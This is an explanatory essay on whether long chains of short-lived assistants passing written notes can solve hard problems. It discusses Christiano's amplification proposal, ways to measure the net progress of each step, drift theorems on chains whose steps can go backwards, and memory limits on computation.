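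Real researchers seem to face a version of the alchemists' problem. The economist Benjamin Jones uses the term *burden of knowledge* for the way each generation has more to learn before it can contribute, as a field accumulates results. His 2009 study of inventors and their patents found that, over time, people made their first invention later in life, specialised more narrowly and worked in larger teams. Fields with more to learn had more specialisation and teamwork than other fields, but people started at about the same age. So researchers seem to manage the burden largely by each learning a smaller part of the subject, rather than learning everything first as the alchemists do.

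A chain with a fixed step budget can't let anyone study for longer, but it can use specialists. Christiano's proposal for spreading a theory over several people is one way to do this. However, the inventors in Jones's teams could talk to each other, so a specialist who misunderstood an answer could ask again. In a chain, the person who knows the answer has already left, and her notes contain only what she thought a later reader would want. Jones's data are good evidence against the strictest version of the alchemists' science, but weaker evidence that specialists could do as well if they never met.

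### Does it matter if the chain is wasteful?

The commenter who described wide state also complained that short-lived assistants couldn't compete with a system that keeps its memory. Christiano agreed but said they were never meant to, because distillation means the trainers don't have to run the whole group. An inefficient group may require more rounds of amplification, but he expected the pace to depend mostly on how quickly the underlying machine learning could pick up new things.

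If distillation works, it also reduces how much the next assistants have to read, because much of what the first group learned is already in the new model's weights. Suppose a group of algebra students somehow worked out a little calculus. In an ordinary chain, the next person would start from arithmetic and have to learn the calculus from the notes. A model trained on the group's answers could start out knowing the calculus and spend its turn on something harder.

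Christiano drew a comparison with AlphaGo, which searches ahead from a position and finds better moves than its network would produce alone. Training then gets the network to produce similar moves immediately, so the next search has a better starting point.

For this to work, the group has to produce better answers than one assistant could. A group that wastes 99% of its time may still manage that. If catching up uses all of the time, the model has nothing new to learn, and further rounds won't change this. Yudkowsky made a related point with an imaginary Go-playing network whose moves get somewhat better the longer it runs, but only up to a certain strength. Its designers could train a second network to jump straight to where the first one is after 100 rounds of thinking and continue from there. The new system would reach the same maximum strength sooner but would not exceed it.

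AlphaGo can keep improving because the rules of Go determine who won. Yudkowsky's network can be scored only by its own evaluations. He thought the same was true of amplification, so it could succeed only if the people in it would become very capable given unlimited time. Christiano accepted that amplification does no better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but considered that good enough.

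He tolerates waste only in the imaginary group that the trainers never run in full. He thought that being even ten times slower than the alternatives would almost totally ruin the finished AI's chances. If a chain uses the same people, or the same unchanged model, from beginning to end, distillation doesn't help, and later members have only the notes.

### Skills that nobody can write down

Notes may be a poor way to pass on some kinds of knowledge. In Slate Star Codex's story, the king's messenger knows Caesar's histories almost by heart but admits he isn't as good a general as Caesar. He also realises that carrying a book on architecture around a building site wouldn't make him an architect, because he wouldn't know what to consider when building a wall and would have to search the whole book each time. The alchemist calls the missing part wisdom, and thinks someone who trained with a master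 for years might pick up some of it.

Christiano took seriously a stricter version of the problem, which he credited to Wei Dai, another participant in these debates. When a person learns a task through long practice, their brain stores a good method in its connections, but they may be able to use that method only when given the same kind of input they learned from. A strong chess player, for example, may glance at a board and know that an attack will fail, but she can't use that skill if she sees only one square at a time. A scientist might similarly need to hold an entire hypothesis in mind at once. If so, cutting her work into small pieces would waste her training as well as her time, because no piece would contain enough for her to apply what she had learned.

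An assistant with a week may be able to take in the whole hypothesis and use everything she has learned. With ten minutes she may not have time, and with an input of 38 words she never could. So skills of this kind are a further reason to expect a few long turns to achieve more than many short ones with the same total time.

If such a skill depends on facts about the world, a group relearning it would have to gather those facts again. Christiano thought the important question was whether people who had never trained for the task could still work out how to do it, given enough copies and enough time. If they could, losing an expert's training wouldn't limit what the group could eventually do. The group might still need much more work to get there, because an expert brings her training to every turn without using any of the budget, whereas a chain that has worked out a written substitute uses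 some of its budget each time a newcomer reads it. Distillation could remove the need for this reading by training the skill into the next model, but only once the group can do the task well enough to supply the examples.

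## How can the useful work of one step be defined and estimated?

Skeptics expect a step to achieve almost nothing on a hard problem, and optimists expect it to achieve enough. Testing either expectation on a real chain requires a way to measure how much a step achieves. The amount an assistant writes is a poor measure. In the puzzle about writing one hundred as a sum, a player who lists sums by hand for ten minutes fills pages but leaves the next player hardly any closer to the answer, while the rule that solves the puzzle fits on one line.

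Net progress, the amount by which a step reduces the remaining work, is a better measure. The *expected remaining work* is the average time a solver who has already read and understood the state would need to reach the answer, working without interruption. If this time is 40 minutes before the step and 34 minutes after it, the step made six minutes of net progress. Net progress can be negative. If an assistant replaces a correct formula with a wrong one, the remaining work goes up, because somebody has to find and undo the mistake.

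The imagined solver should be the same kind of assistant as those in the chain, since an expert might need only five of those 40 minutes. The solver's reading time counts as catching-up time, not remaining work.

Researchers who study programmers have a similar problem measuring output. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, discusses an internal study by the AI company Anthropic in which engineers merged more code changes per day. The review treats this as a measure of output volume rather than of productivity in the strict sense. Counting tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write, also measures volume rather than useful work. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) examines how each step of a small model's reasoning changed its chance of reaching the right answer. The steps that lowered the chance were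 often loops of self-correction or restatements of the problem, which used tokens without improving the answer.

Asking the assistant how far it has got doesn't work well either. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had AI agents handle simulated customer-service tasks and end each message by naming which of four stages they had reached, from gathering information to finished. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right 87–89% of the time once the task was complete, but only 6–12% of the time when it was partly done. After the researchers removed some formatting that their scoring program rejected, GPT-6 Astra showed the opposite pattern, with all its mid-task reports right but only 48% of those at the end. Estimating the minutes remaining would be harder than naming one of four stages.

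### From net progress to the number of steps

A simple model connects the net progress of each step to the length of the chain. It is an illustration, and not an established result. Let b be the step budget, r the catching-up cost and h the handoff cost, all in minutes. If an assistant makes no mistakes and works as fast as someone working alone, each minute of new work takes one minute off the remaining work, so her net progress is

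g = b − r − h.

Before the first step, the remaining work equals the solo work W, the time one uninterrupted assistant would need for the whole problem. When the chain finishes, it is zero. The net progress of all the steps therefore adds up to W, and if every step makes the same progress, the number of steps is

N = W / g = W / (b − r − h).

(To keep this simple, W starts when the solo worker has understood the problem. The first assistant in the chain spends her r minutes reading the problem, and the last spends her h minutes writing up the answer.)

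Suppose a puzzle takes 60 minutes of solo work, and each player needs four minutes to catch up and two for the handoff.

| Step budget (minutes) | Net progress per step (minutes) | Steps | Total working time (minutes) | Overhead factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 60 | 420 | 7 |
| 10 | 4 | 15 | 150 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 6 | 10 | 120 | 2 |
| 16 | 10 | 6 | 96 | 1.6 |

The overhead factor is b / (b − r − h), so it rises steeply as the budget falls toward six minutes. With six minutes or less, the players make no progress.

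By the same formula, the 100,000 scientists, each working one forty-hour week, would match one scientist's year if each made only about 75 seconds of net progress, though a scientist who spends the whole week reading makes less than that.

### Comparing different step budgets

It is hard to see from outside when a player stops catching up and starts new work. But the model allows an estimate from the number of steps alone, if different teams work on the same problem with different budgets. Turning the equation for N upside down gives

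1/N = b/W − (r + h)/W.

This is a straight line in b. Its slope is 1/W, and it reaches zero where the budget equals r + h.

Suppose teams with ten minutes per turn need 15 steps, and teams with 16 minutes need 6. Then 1/N rises from 1/15 to 1/6, an increase of 1/10 over six extra minutes. The slope is 1/60, so the total work W is 60 minutes. Each ten-minute step must have made 60/15 = 4 minutes of net progress, so catching up and the handoff together took the other six minutes, though this estimate can't show how long each took.

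A third time budget can test the line, which predicts 10 steps at 12 minutes per turn. If teams regularly need 14 and aren't making many mistakes, then catching up and handing off can't take a constant six minutes.

But if they do need 10 steps, r + h may still vary with the budget. Suppose the solo work actually takes 45 minutes, and players with longer turns leave more for the next player to read, so that r + h is 4.5 minutes plus a quarter of the budget. Then the net progress per step is 3, 4.5 and 7.5 minutes at the three budgets, and the teams again need 15, 10 and 6 steps. These results fit the same line exactly, even though the estimates of W and r + h are both wrong. Timing a few people who solve the puzzle alone would help to tell the two cases apart.

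Rounding adds more uncertainty. A team that needs 15 steps finishes during the fifteenth, so W/g could be between 14 and 15. With the same allowance for the 6 steps, W could be from about 45 to 63 minutes, and r + h from about 5.5 to 7. Experimenters would need several budgets and many teams, especially since nobody can solve the same puzzle twice as a newcomer.

Unfinished chains cause a more serious error. If a team gives up after 12 steps, we know only that N is more than 12. Leaving such teams out would bias the estimate, because they will mostly be the ones with short turns. If leaving them out brought the average for ten-minute turns down from 15 steps to 11, the line would give about 79 minutes of solo work and only 2.8 minutes for catching up and the handoff, less than half the true figure. Experimenters could use the median number of steps instead of the average, because the median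 doesn't depend on how long the slowest teams would have taken. This works only if more than half the teams at each budget finish, and in the real relay games most didn't.

### Giving the notes to fresh solvers

A more direct method is to freeze the states before and after a step, give each to a different group of people who have never seen the problem, and time how long they take to finish. Suppose people need 50 minutes on average from the state after the third step, including four minutes of reading, and 44 minutes from the state after the fourth, including six minutes of reading. The remaining work fell from 46 minutes to 38, so the fourth step made eight minutes of net progress. The total time fell by only six minutes because the notes got longer and took two more minutes to read. To exclude reading time, the experimenters could let everyone read for as long as they like and start the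 clock once they can answer a few questions about the notes.

In a 15-step chain, testing the state at the start of each step on ten newcomers would take 150 people. This is much easier with language models, which can start afresh as often as the researchers want.

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, ran an experiment of this kind with AI agents that fix bugs in real software projects. They interrupted an agent at set points, such as its first edit or its first test result, and froze the code. Other agents then took over. Some received only the code and the original task, while others also received the first agent's full log or notes made from it. The experiment covered 75 tasks and 181 interruption points. When the model Qwen3.6-27B took over from another run of itself, it needed a median of 99 events (its own actions and their results) with the code alone, 53 to 55 with notes and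 41 with the full log. Notes or logs also reduced the number of events by 20–58% when two other models took over.

Because every successor at a given point started from the same code, these differences show how much good notes save the next agent, but not how much the interrupted agent had achieved. Measuring that would require comparing successors who started from consecutive points in the same task. The published medians for different kinds of interruption don't allow this, because only 31 of the 75 tasks reached the last kind, an edit after a failed test, and those tasks may well have been harder. KC and Budathoki also left out the effort of writing the notes, and ran most takeovers only once.

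At the 110 points where the work was unfinished, successors that saw only the code fixed the bug 14–24% of the time, so most of those runs give no finishing time. At another 61 points, the first agent had already fixed the bug. Its successor only had to leave the code alone, but one that didn't know this could undo the fix. One model, Devstral, ended with working code in 77% of these cases when it saw only the code, and in 98% when it also had summary notes.

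An easier method is to ask an expert to judge how much work is left. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, did this in its *Research Update* (2025) for 15 attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at tasks from two open-source projects. None was good enough to merge. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to get an attempt into shape, while the original maintainers had taken 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks. Even the four attempts that passed all the maintainers' tests needed an estimated 26 more minutes on average, for things like missing tests and documentation. METR describes these estimates as very rough and subjective, but they cast doubt on treating passing tests as a sign that no work remains.

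### Sorting the log by activity

If an assistant's work leaves a detailed log, researchers can label each part as reading, new work or handoff and add up the time spent on each. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) applied a similar method to people. It used recordings of developers working with AI agents to calculate the percentage of time each developer spent on activities such as writing prompts or reviewing the agent's output. Two researchers independently labelled the same fifth of the recordings.

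For AI agents, a program can do most of the labelling. The program in *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) sorts actions into 13 types and can distinguish browsing through a whole file from looking up a particular passage, or a first edit from a second edit to the same file. The method in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) gives each turn one of five labels: locating the relevant code, reproducing the bug, fixing it, verifying the fix, or other. It has no label for writing a handoff, which would presumably count as "other". In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025), 8.3% of actions didn't fit any useful category.

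The harder problem is that some reading is useful work, not just catching up. Suppose a player reads the previous player's code to find out what it does and notices that a loop stops one number too early. The log records only two minutes of reading, but finding that bug may have been the most useful thing anyone did in the chain. Someone working alone on another person's program also has to read it, and that reading is part of the solo work.

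One could try to separate new work from catching up by checking whether anyone in the chain had read the same thing before. A newcomer who opens a file that no earlier assistant has opened is doing new work, but if three others have already studied it, she is probably catching up. *SWE-Trail* (2026) makes a similar count for single agents, treating every reading of a file after the first as a repeat. On two sets of programming tasks, 44–48% of file reads were repeats. These agents weren't taking over from anyone, so much re-reading happens without any handoff, some of it to check the agent's own edits. Only the re-reading beyond what a solo worker would do should count towards r.

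Time spent tidying the notes is also hard to score. Suppose that in the chain with ten-minute turns, the sixth player only rewrites the notes, so that every later player can read them in three minutes instead of four. Her net progress is zero, but the chain now finishes in 14 steps instead of 15, because the first five players have done 20 minutes of the work and the remaining 40 minutes take eight more turns at five minutes of progress each. Judged by net progress alone, she would look like the worst player on the team. It is better to record the change in reading time alongside net progress, and to remember that every later player benefits from it.

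### Distance to the goal and chance of success

The closest published match to net progress comes from robotics. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) trained a model on recordings of robots doing tasks to predict from a scene how many time steps were left until the goal. They then rewarded each action by the prediction before it minus the prediction after it. In one task, a robot had to push a peg into a socket. The prediction rose when the robot dropped the peg, stayed high when it picked the peg up at a bad angle, and fell when it dropped the peg again and had a chance to grip it properly. The robot sees the whole scene at once, so nobody has to write or read notes.

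In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) sampled several continuations of the same partial reasoning to see how much longer the model would go on, much like a fresh-solver test. But they define progress as the tokens written so far divided by that number plus the tokens still to come. A model that has written 1,000 tokens and has 1,000 left is therefore at 50%. If it then follows a dead end for 1,000 tokens and returns to where it was, it moves up to 67%, although its net progress is zero. In *ViStep-RL* (2026), a visual agent that loses a verified result and later recovers it is credited with no progress for the whole detour. Net progress over such a detour is also zero, because the loss and the gain cancel out.

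Most other measures use the chance of success. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning at various points, let the model finish it 128 times from each, and counted how often it reached the right answer. If the count goes up between two points, the reasoning in between made progress. This method is good at finding insights. For example, one competition problem becomes easy once a student notices that n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 is the square of n² + 3n + 1, and a line like that can greatly raise the chance of success. The researchers also found long stretches with no rise, and sharp drops when a model followed a promising idea that did not work.

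Routine work doesn't change the chance of success, however. Bachmann and colleagues point out that a model may have to do a long multiplication that it always gets right. Its chance of success is the same before and after the multiplication, but it can't skip it. If the thirteen clerks who multiplied 347 by 28 never make mistakes, their chance of success is 100% from the beginning. Every clerk would therefore score zero, even though the remaining work falls with almost every one of them.

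*AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) also scores an action by how much it changes the estimated chance of success. In its example, an agent has to log in to a website before it can post a comment. Opening the login page takes the agent away from the page with the comment box, so a crude measure of distance would count this as a step backwards. With an accurate estimate of either the remaining work or the chance of success, the agent loses nothing by taking this detour. Accurate estimates are difficult to get. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) notes that when only the final outcome has a score, there is no objective truth about progress to compare an estimate with. The researchers could only check their estimates indirectly, for instance by seeing whether they were higher in runs that later succeeded.

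The chance of success is still defined when a solver might never finish, which is an important advantage over remaining work. If one solver in ten would never finish, the average remaining work is infinite, however fast the other nine are. A time limit or a median avoids this problem. But if no single assistant could ever solve the problem, as with Yudkowsky's assistants who have to learn calculus from scratch every day, even the median is undefined. W is then undefined too, so the formula N = W/g can't be used, although the chain might still succeed.

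One can then measure how often a solver succeeds within a fixed time, starting from the state after each step. Bachmann and colleagues gave a weaker model the beginning of a stronger model's reasoning, and found that as little as 20% of it could be enough for the weaker model to solve problems it had never solved alone. That first fifth was clearly useful, even though the weaker model had no finite solo time to compare it with. But on a very hard problem, the chance of success may stay at zero for hundreds of steps while assistants build up a theory. A more capable solver might be able to use their early results, in which case her remaining time would fall. That drop would measure how much work the chain has saved an expert, which could be nothing if the assistants are only rediscovering what she already knows.

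## When does a longer chain finish, and when does it stall?

The formula N = W / (b − r − h) assumes that catching up takes the same time at every step and that no assistant makes a mistake. Dropping these assumptions one at a time shows when adding steps is enough to solve a problem. The numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and don't come from a real chain.

### When catching up always takes the same time

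Suppose a problem needs 60 minutes of solo work, each assistant has ten minutes, and catching up and handing off together take nine. Each step then makes one minute of progress, so the chain needs 60 steps and 600 minutes, ten times the solo work. Doubling each assistant's time to 20 minutes leaves 11 for new work, so the chain needs only six steps, a tenth as many.

The chain needs 600 steps if catching up and the handoff take 9.9 of the ten minutes, and it never finishes if they take all ten.

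This case supports much of the optimists' view. A chain that makes six seconds of progress per turn will eventually solve the problem, and as with the clerks, the overhead factor doesn't depend on the problem's size. But skeptics can point out that with ten-minute turns, one extra minute of reading can keep a chain that would otherwise solve problems of any length from solving any at all.

### When there is more to read each time

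Now suppose that catching up takes longer as the work advances, as it did in the alchemists' imaginary science. Each assistant still has ten minutes and spends one on the handoff. Catching up takes two minutes at the start, plus a tenth of a minute for every minute of progress the chain has made so far. If the chain has made m minutes of progress, then r = 2 + 0.1m, and the next step adds

g = 10 − 1 − (2 + 0.1m) = 7 − 0.1m.

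The first assistant adds seven minutes and the second 6.3. At m = 70 there would be nothing left to add. Each step covers a tenth of the distance still separating the chain from 70, because 7 − 0.1m is a tenth of 70 − m. That distance is 70 at the start and 70 × 0.9ᵏ after k steps, so the progress after k steps is

mₖ = 70(1 − 0.9ᵏ).

A 60-minute problem takes 19 steps. An 80-minute problem is impossible at any length, since the total never reaches 70.

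In *Cultural evolution by capital accumulation*, André and Baumard (2020) compare such a ceiling to the height of a tower in a short story by Dino Buzzati. The tower stops growing when its builders need the whole working day to climb up and down.

Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, found the same thing in a simulation. Each simulated person had 1,000 units of effort for a lifetime. Copying an existing idea took five units, trying out a new one took ten, and people had to learn the ideas in order. Copying 200 ideas would therefore use up a lifetime's effort. A larger population helped at first because somebody was more likely to find the best idea at each stage. But when everyone could copy the best idea at each stage, adding people beyond about 100 made almost no difference.

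As evidence that real subjects work like this, Mesoudi pointed out that British students learn mathematics in roughly the order in which people discovered it, and that even master's students learn nothing discovered after about 1900. This shows there is a lot to learn, but not that mathematics is near a ceiling, because mathematicians have gone on proving theorems since then.

The ceiling depends heavily on how reading time grows. Reading time grows in proportion to the work done if a newcomer has to understand every earlier result. If the notes have a good index and she only has to find the right page, it may grow more like a logarithm. Suppose r = 2 + ln(1 + m). Once the chain is well under way, doubling the work done adds only about 42 seconds of reading. Net progress is then 7 − ln(1 + m), which reaches zero when m is e⁷ − 1, or about 1,096 minutes.

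| Solo work (minutes) | Steps if r = 2 + 0.1m | Steps if r = 2 + ln(1 + m) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | 7 |
| 60 | 19 | 16 |
| 65 | 26 | 18 |
| 80 | never finishes | 24 |
| 500 | never finishes | about 350 |
| 1,000 | never finishes | about 2,100 |
| 1,200 | never finishes | never finishes |

The two chains perform about equally well on short problems, so they would be hard to tell apart in an experiment with 30-minute puzzles. Longer steps help the logarithmic chain far more. With 20 minutes per step, the ceiling rises from 70 minutes to 170 in the proportional case. In the logarithmic case it rises to e¹⁷ − 1 minutes, which is about 24 million minutes, or 46 years of work around the clock.

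The skeptics' central claim holds in this model, because no number of assistants can get past the ceiling. But this supports their pessimism about a particular problem only if they can show that the problem lies above the ceiling. An optimist can accept the ceiling and still argue that decent notes will make it too high to matter.

### How small mechanical steps can remove the ceiling

A long enough chain can do any amount of work if every assistant has at least some fixed amount of time left for new work. The clerks who multiply numbers meet this condition because their reading time doesn't grow.

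Suppose the 80-minute problem that the chain with proportional reading time could never solve also has a mechanical procedure, which would take one person 8,000 minutes, a hundred times as long as thinking it through. Suppose each assistant who follows the procedure spends nine of her ten minutes finding her place and recording where she stopped. The chain then needs 8,000 steps, or about eight weeks around the clock. That is a thousand times the 80 minutes one person would need to think it through, but the chain finishes, and a procedure twice as long would take only twice as many steps.

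As skeptics suspect, the chain gets past the ceiling because its members have stopped trying to understand what they are working on. If finding the procedure takes more than 70 minutes of ordinary progress, the chain will stall before any clerk can start.

A chain can sometimes work with larger steps, depending on how much of the earlier work an assistant can use without understanding it. André and Baumard point out that people benefit from internal combustion engines while knowing almost nothing about how they work. Likewise, a programmer in a relay can call a function that tests for prime numbers without reading its code, and spend her ten minutes on something that requires thought. If most of what a chain produces can be used this way, the reading time may grow slowly or not at all.

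Better tools may also make catching up faster, but they may only postpone the stall. The workers in Buzzati's tower could have built a lift. In some of Mesoudi's simulations, ideas became easier to learn and discover as knowledge accumulated. Progress was slow at first and then very fast, until it reached a new ceiling set by his assumption that learning an idea always takes at least one unit of effort. In André and Baumard's model, knowledge made people more productive in general, but in its simplest version learning still ended up taking all the available time.

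### When steps can go backwards

A step can also undo progress, because an assistant may break something that worked or write a wrong conclusion in the notes. Suppose a problem needs 20 units of progress. Each step moves the chain one unit forward with probability p and otherwise one unit back, except that progress never falls below zero. The chain takes 90 steps on average to finish if p is 0.6, and about 49,800 if p is 0.4.

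To see why, write q for 1 − p, and let Dᵢ be the average number of steps needed to get from i units to i + 1. At zero the chain can only wait for a successful step, so D₀ = 1/p. Anywhere else, it takes one step, which is enough with probability p. With probability q the chain drops to i − 1, and has to climb back to i and then try again for i + 1. That adds Dᵢ₋₁ + Dᵢ steps on average, so

Dᵢ = 1 + q(Dᵢ₋₁ + Dᵢ),

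which rearranges to

Dᵢ = 1/p + (q/p)Dᵢ₋₁.

With p = 0.6, each D is 1.67 plus two-thirds of the previous D. The values start at 1.67, 2.78 and 3.52, never exceed five, and add up to 90 steps over the twenty units. With p = 0.4, each D is 2.5 plus 1.5 times the previous D. The values start at 2.5, 6.25 and 11.9, but the last unit alone takes 16,621 steps on average, and the total is 49,764. If each step takes ten minutes, the chain with p = 0.6 takes an average of 15 hours and the chain with p = 0.4 takes 346 days.

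| Units needed | Average steps, p = 0.6 | Average steps, p = 0.5 | Average steps, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 110 | 800 |
| 20 | 90 | 420 | 49,764 |
| 40 | 190 | 1,640 | 166 million |

People who trust long chains can point out that they tolerate a lot of error. Even when four steps in ten undo earlier work, the time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. The chain with p = 0.4 is also certain to finish eventually, because it will at some point have enough lucky steps in a row. But at ten minutes a step, its 166 million steps would take more than 3,000 years, so the skeptics are right about that chain for practical purposes.

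### Two theorems about drift

This behaviour isn't limited to steps of one unit. Computer scientists have studied it in randomised search, where a program looks for a good solution by making random changes and keeping the ones that seem to help. They call the average change in the distance to the goal the *drift*. Jun He and Xin Yao introduced the simplest result to this field in *Drift analysis and average time complexity of evolutionary algorithms* (2001). Mathematicians had already proved it under other names, as Lengler recounts in *Drift Analysis* (2017).

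Let Xₜ be the distance left after t steps, and T the number of steps until it reaches zero. The *additive drift theorem* has two conditions. The distance must never be negative, and there must be a fixed δ > 0 such that, until the goal, each step reduces the distance by at least δ on average, whatever has happened so far. Then

E[T] ≤ E[X₀]/δ,

where E stands for the average. The reason is that the steps together remove at least δ × E[T] on average, and they can't remove more distance than there was at the start. If each step reduces the distance by at most δ on average, and the average size of a step is bounded, then the inequality holds the other way round.

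With p = 0.6, each step gains at least 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 units on average, so the theorem gives at most 20/0.2 = 100 steps. The true figure is 90 because a bad step loses nothing when the chain is already at zero.

Kötzing (2024) gives a general version of the theorem in *Theory of Stochastic Drift*, and illustrates it with a lottery winner who has a million dollars and spends 10,000 a day on average. The money lasts 100 days on average, even if she wins some back one day and gambles more the next. Assistants can vary in the same way, as some may read slowly and some may do damage. As long as the average net progress is at least some fixed positive amount δ at every stage, dividing the work by δ gives an upper limit on the average number of steps, apart from rounding at the end. The theorem doesn't apply to the chain with proportional reading time on an 80-minute problem, because its net progress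 shrinks towards zero and eventually falls below any fixed δ.

An average can still be misleading when the drift is weak. Lengler describes a gambler who starts with one dollar, bets a dollar at a time, and loses each bet with probability 0.500001. She plays 500,000 games on average before she is broke, yet at least 70% of such gamblers are broke within 27 games. A few extremely long runs produce the high average. A chain one unit from the end of a huge problem, with barely more good steps than bad ones, would behave the same way.

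When the drift points away from the goal, the relevant result is the *negative drift theorem*, which Oliveto and Witt (2012) correct in *Erratum*. The chain starts at distance b or more from the goal, and the target is a smaller distance a, with ℓ = b − a. The theorem has two conditions. First, whenever the distance is between a and b, the next step must increase it by at least some fixed ε > 0 on average, whatever has happened before. Second, whenever the distance is greater than a, the probability that a step changes it by j or more, in either direction, must be at most K/(1 + η)ʲ for every whole number j. Here η is a positive constant, and K is at least 1 and may grow with ℓ, but more slowly than ℓ/log ℓ. Under these conditions, for some constant c > 0, the probability of reaching the target within 2^(cℓ/K) steps is exponentially small in ℓ/K.

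The chain with p = 0.4 meets both conditions. It moves away from the goal by an average of 0.2 units per step and never moves more than one unit at a time, so K can stay fixed. At zero progress it can't move farther away, but the theorem doesn't require it to. The time needed must therefore grow exponentially with the length of the problem.

Oliveto and Witt had to correct the theorem because their earlier version limited only the jumps towards the goal. Suppose nearly every step brings a chain one unit closer to the end, but once in a million steps an assistant makes a mistake that adds two million units of work. On average, each step moves the chain about one unit further away, yet a chain that starts 20 units from the end will almost certainly finish in 20 steps. Frequent small mistakes can be far worse for a chain than rare large ones, even when the average damage is the same.

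The theorem doesn't give the size of c, so it can't be used to tell whether a particular chain needs a thousand steps or a billion. *A Survey on Recent Progress in the Theory of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2020) describes a method that gives actual numbers by putting the distance on an exponential scale. For the chain with p = 0.4, a state with i units of progress gets a score of 1.5ⁱ. A good step multiplies the score by 1.5 and a bad one divides it by 1.5. With these probabilities, the average score stays the same except at zero, where it rises by 0.2 because a bad step does no harm. The score has to go from 1 to 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325. The lower-bound half of the additive drift theorem shows that this takes at least 3,324/0.2, or about 16,600 steps on average. The bound is a third of the true figure, but it is enough to show that the chain can't be expected to finish in a few hundred steps.

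### How much checking would help?

The chance of a mistake can change along the chain. For example, assistants may misread the notes more often as the notes get longer. Kötzing describes processes that approach the goal well at first and meet a *headwind* near the end, where the average step goes backwards. Suppose p is 0.6 for the first 15 units and 0.4 for the last five. The recurrence for Dᵢ gives about 238 steps, compared with 90 without the headwind. If p is 0.4 for the last ten units instead, the chain needs about 1,675 steps. A chain can therefore get through a short headwind, but the number of extra steps grows quickly with the headwind's length.

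Catching even some of the mistakes can greatly shorten a chain. Suppose p is again 0.4 throughout, but a check undoes half of the bad steps, leaving the chain where it was. Each step now goes forward with probability 0.4 and back with probability 0.3, and the average number of steps falls from 49,764 to about 170. Even if every check took an extra turn, the chain would need only about 340 turns. If the check caught every bad step, the average would fall to 50 steps, because the chain would need only 20 successes at 0.4 per step.

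An imperfect check can be enough to reverse a long chain's drift toward failure, which is probably the best reply to skeptics who expect mistakes to ruin it. But somebody has to be able to recognise a bad step when it happens. Project Euler checks only final answers, so a relay player can't use it to test a half-finished program, and in one real relay a bug survived although 41 players took part.

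## Which tasks allow much work from a small memory?

Computers spend time on something much like catching up. A processor can calculate only with the data in its fast memory, which is small, and has to load everything else from a larger, slower store. Loading takes time and produces nothing new. For some tasks, computer scientists have proved how much work a processor can do for each number it loads, and the amount varies enormously between tasks. Applying these results to people or language models is an analogy, but it gives an idea of which tasks might suit a chain.

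### Tasks that need only a short note

Suppose a chain must add a million numbers, none larger than 1,000. Each assistant needs only the total so far and its place in the list. The total never exceeds a billion, which fits into 30 bits, and nobody has to look at any number twice.

Some less obvious tasks are almost as easy. Roughgarden's lecture notes, *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), mention finding the item that makes up more than half of a list, when we know there is one. The reader remembers one candidate and a counter. The counter goes up when the next item matches the candidate and down when it doesn't. Whenever the counter is at zero, the next item becomes the candidate. This works because every decrease cancels two different items, and an item that fills more than half the list can't be cancelled completely.

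If no item fills more than half the list, the method still ends with a candidate, which is then wrong. Roughgarden points out that no method with a small memory can tell in a single reading whether there is a majority. But the reader can check with a second reading, by counting how often the candidate appears.

### Multiplying two matrices

A matrix is a grid of numbers. To multiply two matrices, A and B, a processor computes each entry of the answer by multiplying the numbers in a row of A by the corresponding numbers in a column of B and adding the results. If both matrices are 1,000 by 1,000, this takes a billion multiplications. If the fast memory has room for only 10,000 numbers, the processor has to load many of the two million numbers in A and B more than once.

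The simplest method computes the answer row by row. Each row needs all of B, but at most 1% of B can still be in memory from the previous row, so the processor loads almost a billion numbers, about one for every multiplication.

Marchal (2020), in *Introduction to data movement and pebble-game models*, compares this with a method that cuts the matrices into square blocks. With blocks of side 57, one block each of A, B and the answer fit into memory together, since they contain 3 × 57² = 9,747 numbers in total. Multiplying two blocks takes 57³ = 185,193 multiplications. If the answer block stays in memory, the processor loads only the other two blocks, or 2 × 57² = 6,498 numbers, so it does about 28 multiplications per number loaded. The whole job takes about 35 million loads instead of almost a billion.

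The work per number loaded is half the side of a block, and the side grows with the square root of the memory, so quadrupling the memory doubles the work per number loaded. With room for 40,000 numbers, the blocks could have side 115, and the processor would do about 57 multiplications for each number loaded.

### The red-blue pebble game

To find out how much better any arrangement could be, Hong and Kung (1981), in *I/O Complexity*, turned the problem into a game. The board is a diagram of the calculation, in which every point is a number and arrows lead to each result from the numbers used to calculate it. A red pebble on a point means that the number is in fast memory, and a blue pebble means that it is in the slow store. The player has only S red pebbles but any number of blue ones. At the start there are blue pebbles on the inputs, and the aim is to get blue pebbles onto the final results.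 The player may

- put a red pebble on a point that has a blue one, which loads the number;
- put a blue pebble on a point that has a red one, which stores it;
- put a red pebble on a point if all the points leading to it have red pebbles, which calculates it;
- remove any pebble.

Only the first two moves count towards the score. For example, to calculate a × b + c with three red pebbles, the player loads a and b, calculates their product, removes the pebbles from a and b, loads c, calculates the sum and stores it. This takes four transfers. Players may also recalculate a number instead of storing it. Williams's theorem about memory takes this technique to an extreme.

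Hong and Kung proved that the ordinary method of multiplying n by n matrices needs at least a constant times n³/√S transfers, however the player orders the moves. Smith, Lowery and colleagues (2017), in *A Tight I/O Lower Bound for Matrix Multiplication*, found that the constant is 2, apart from smaller terms.

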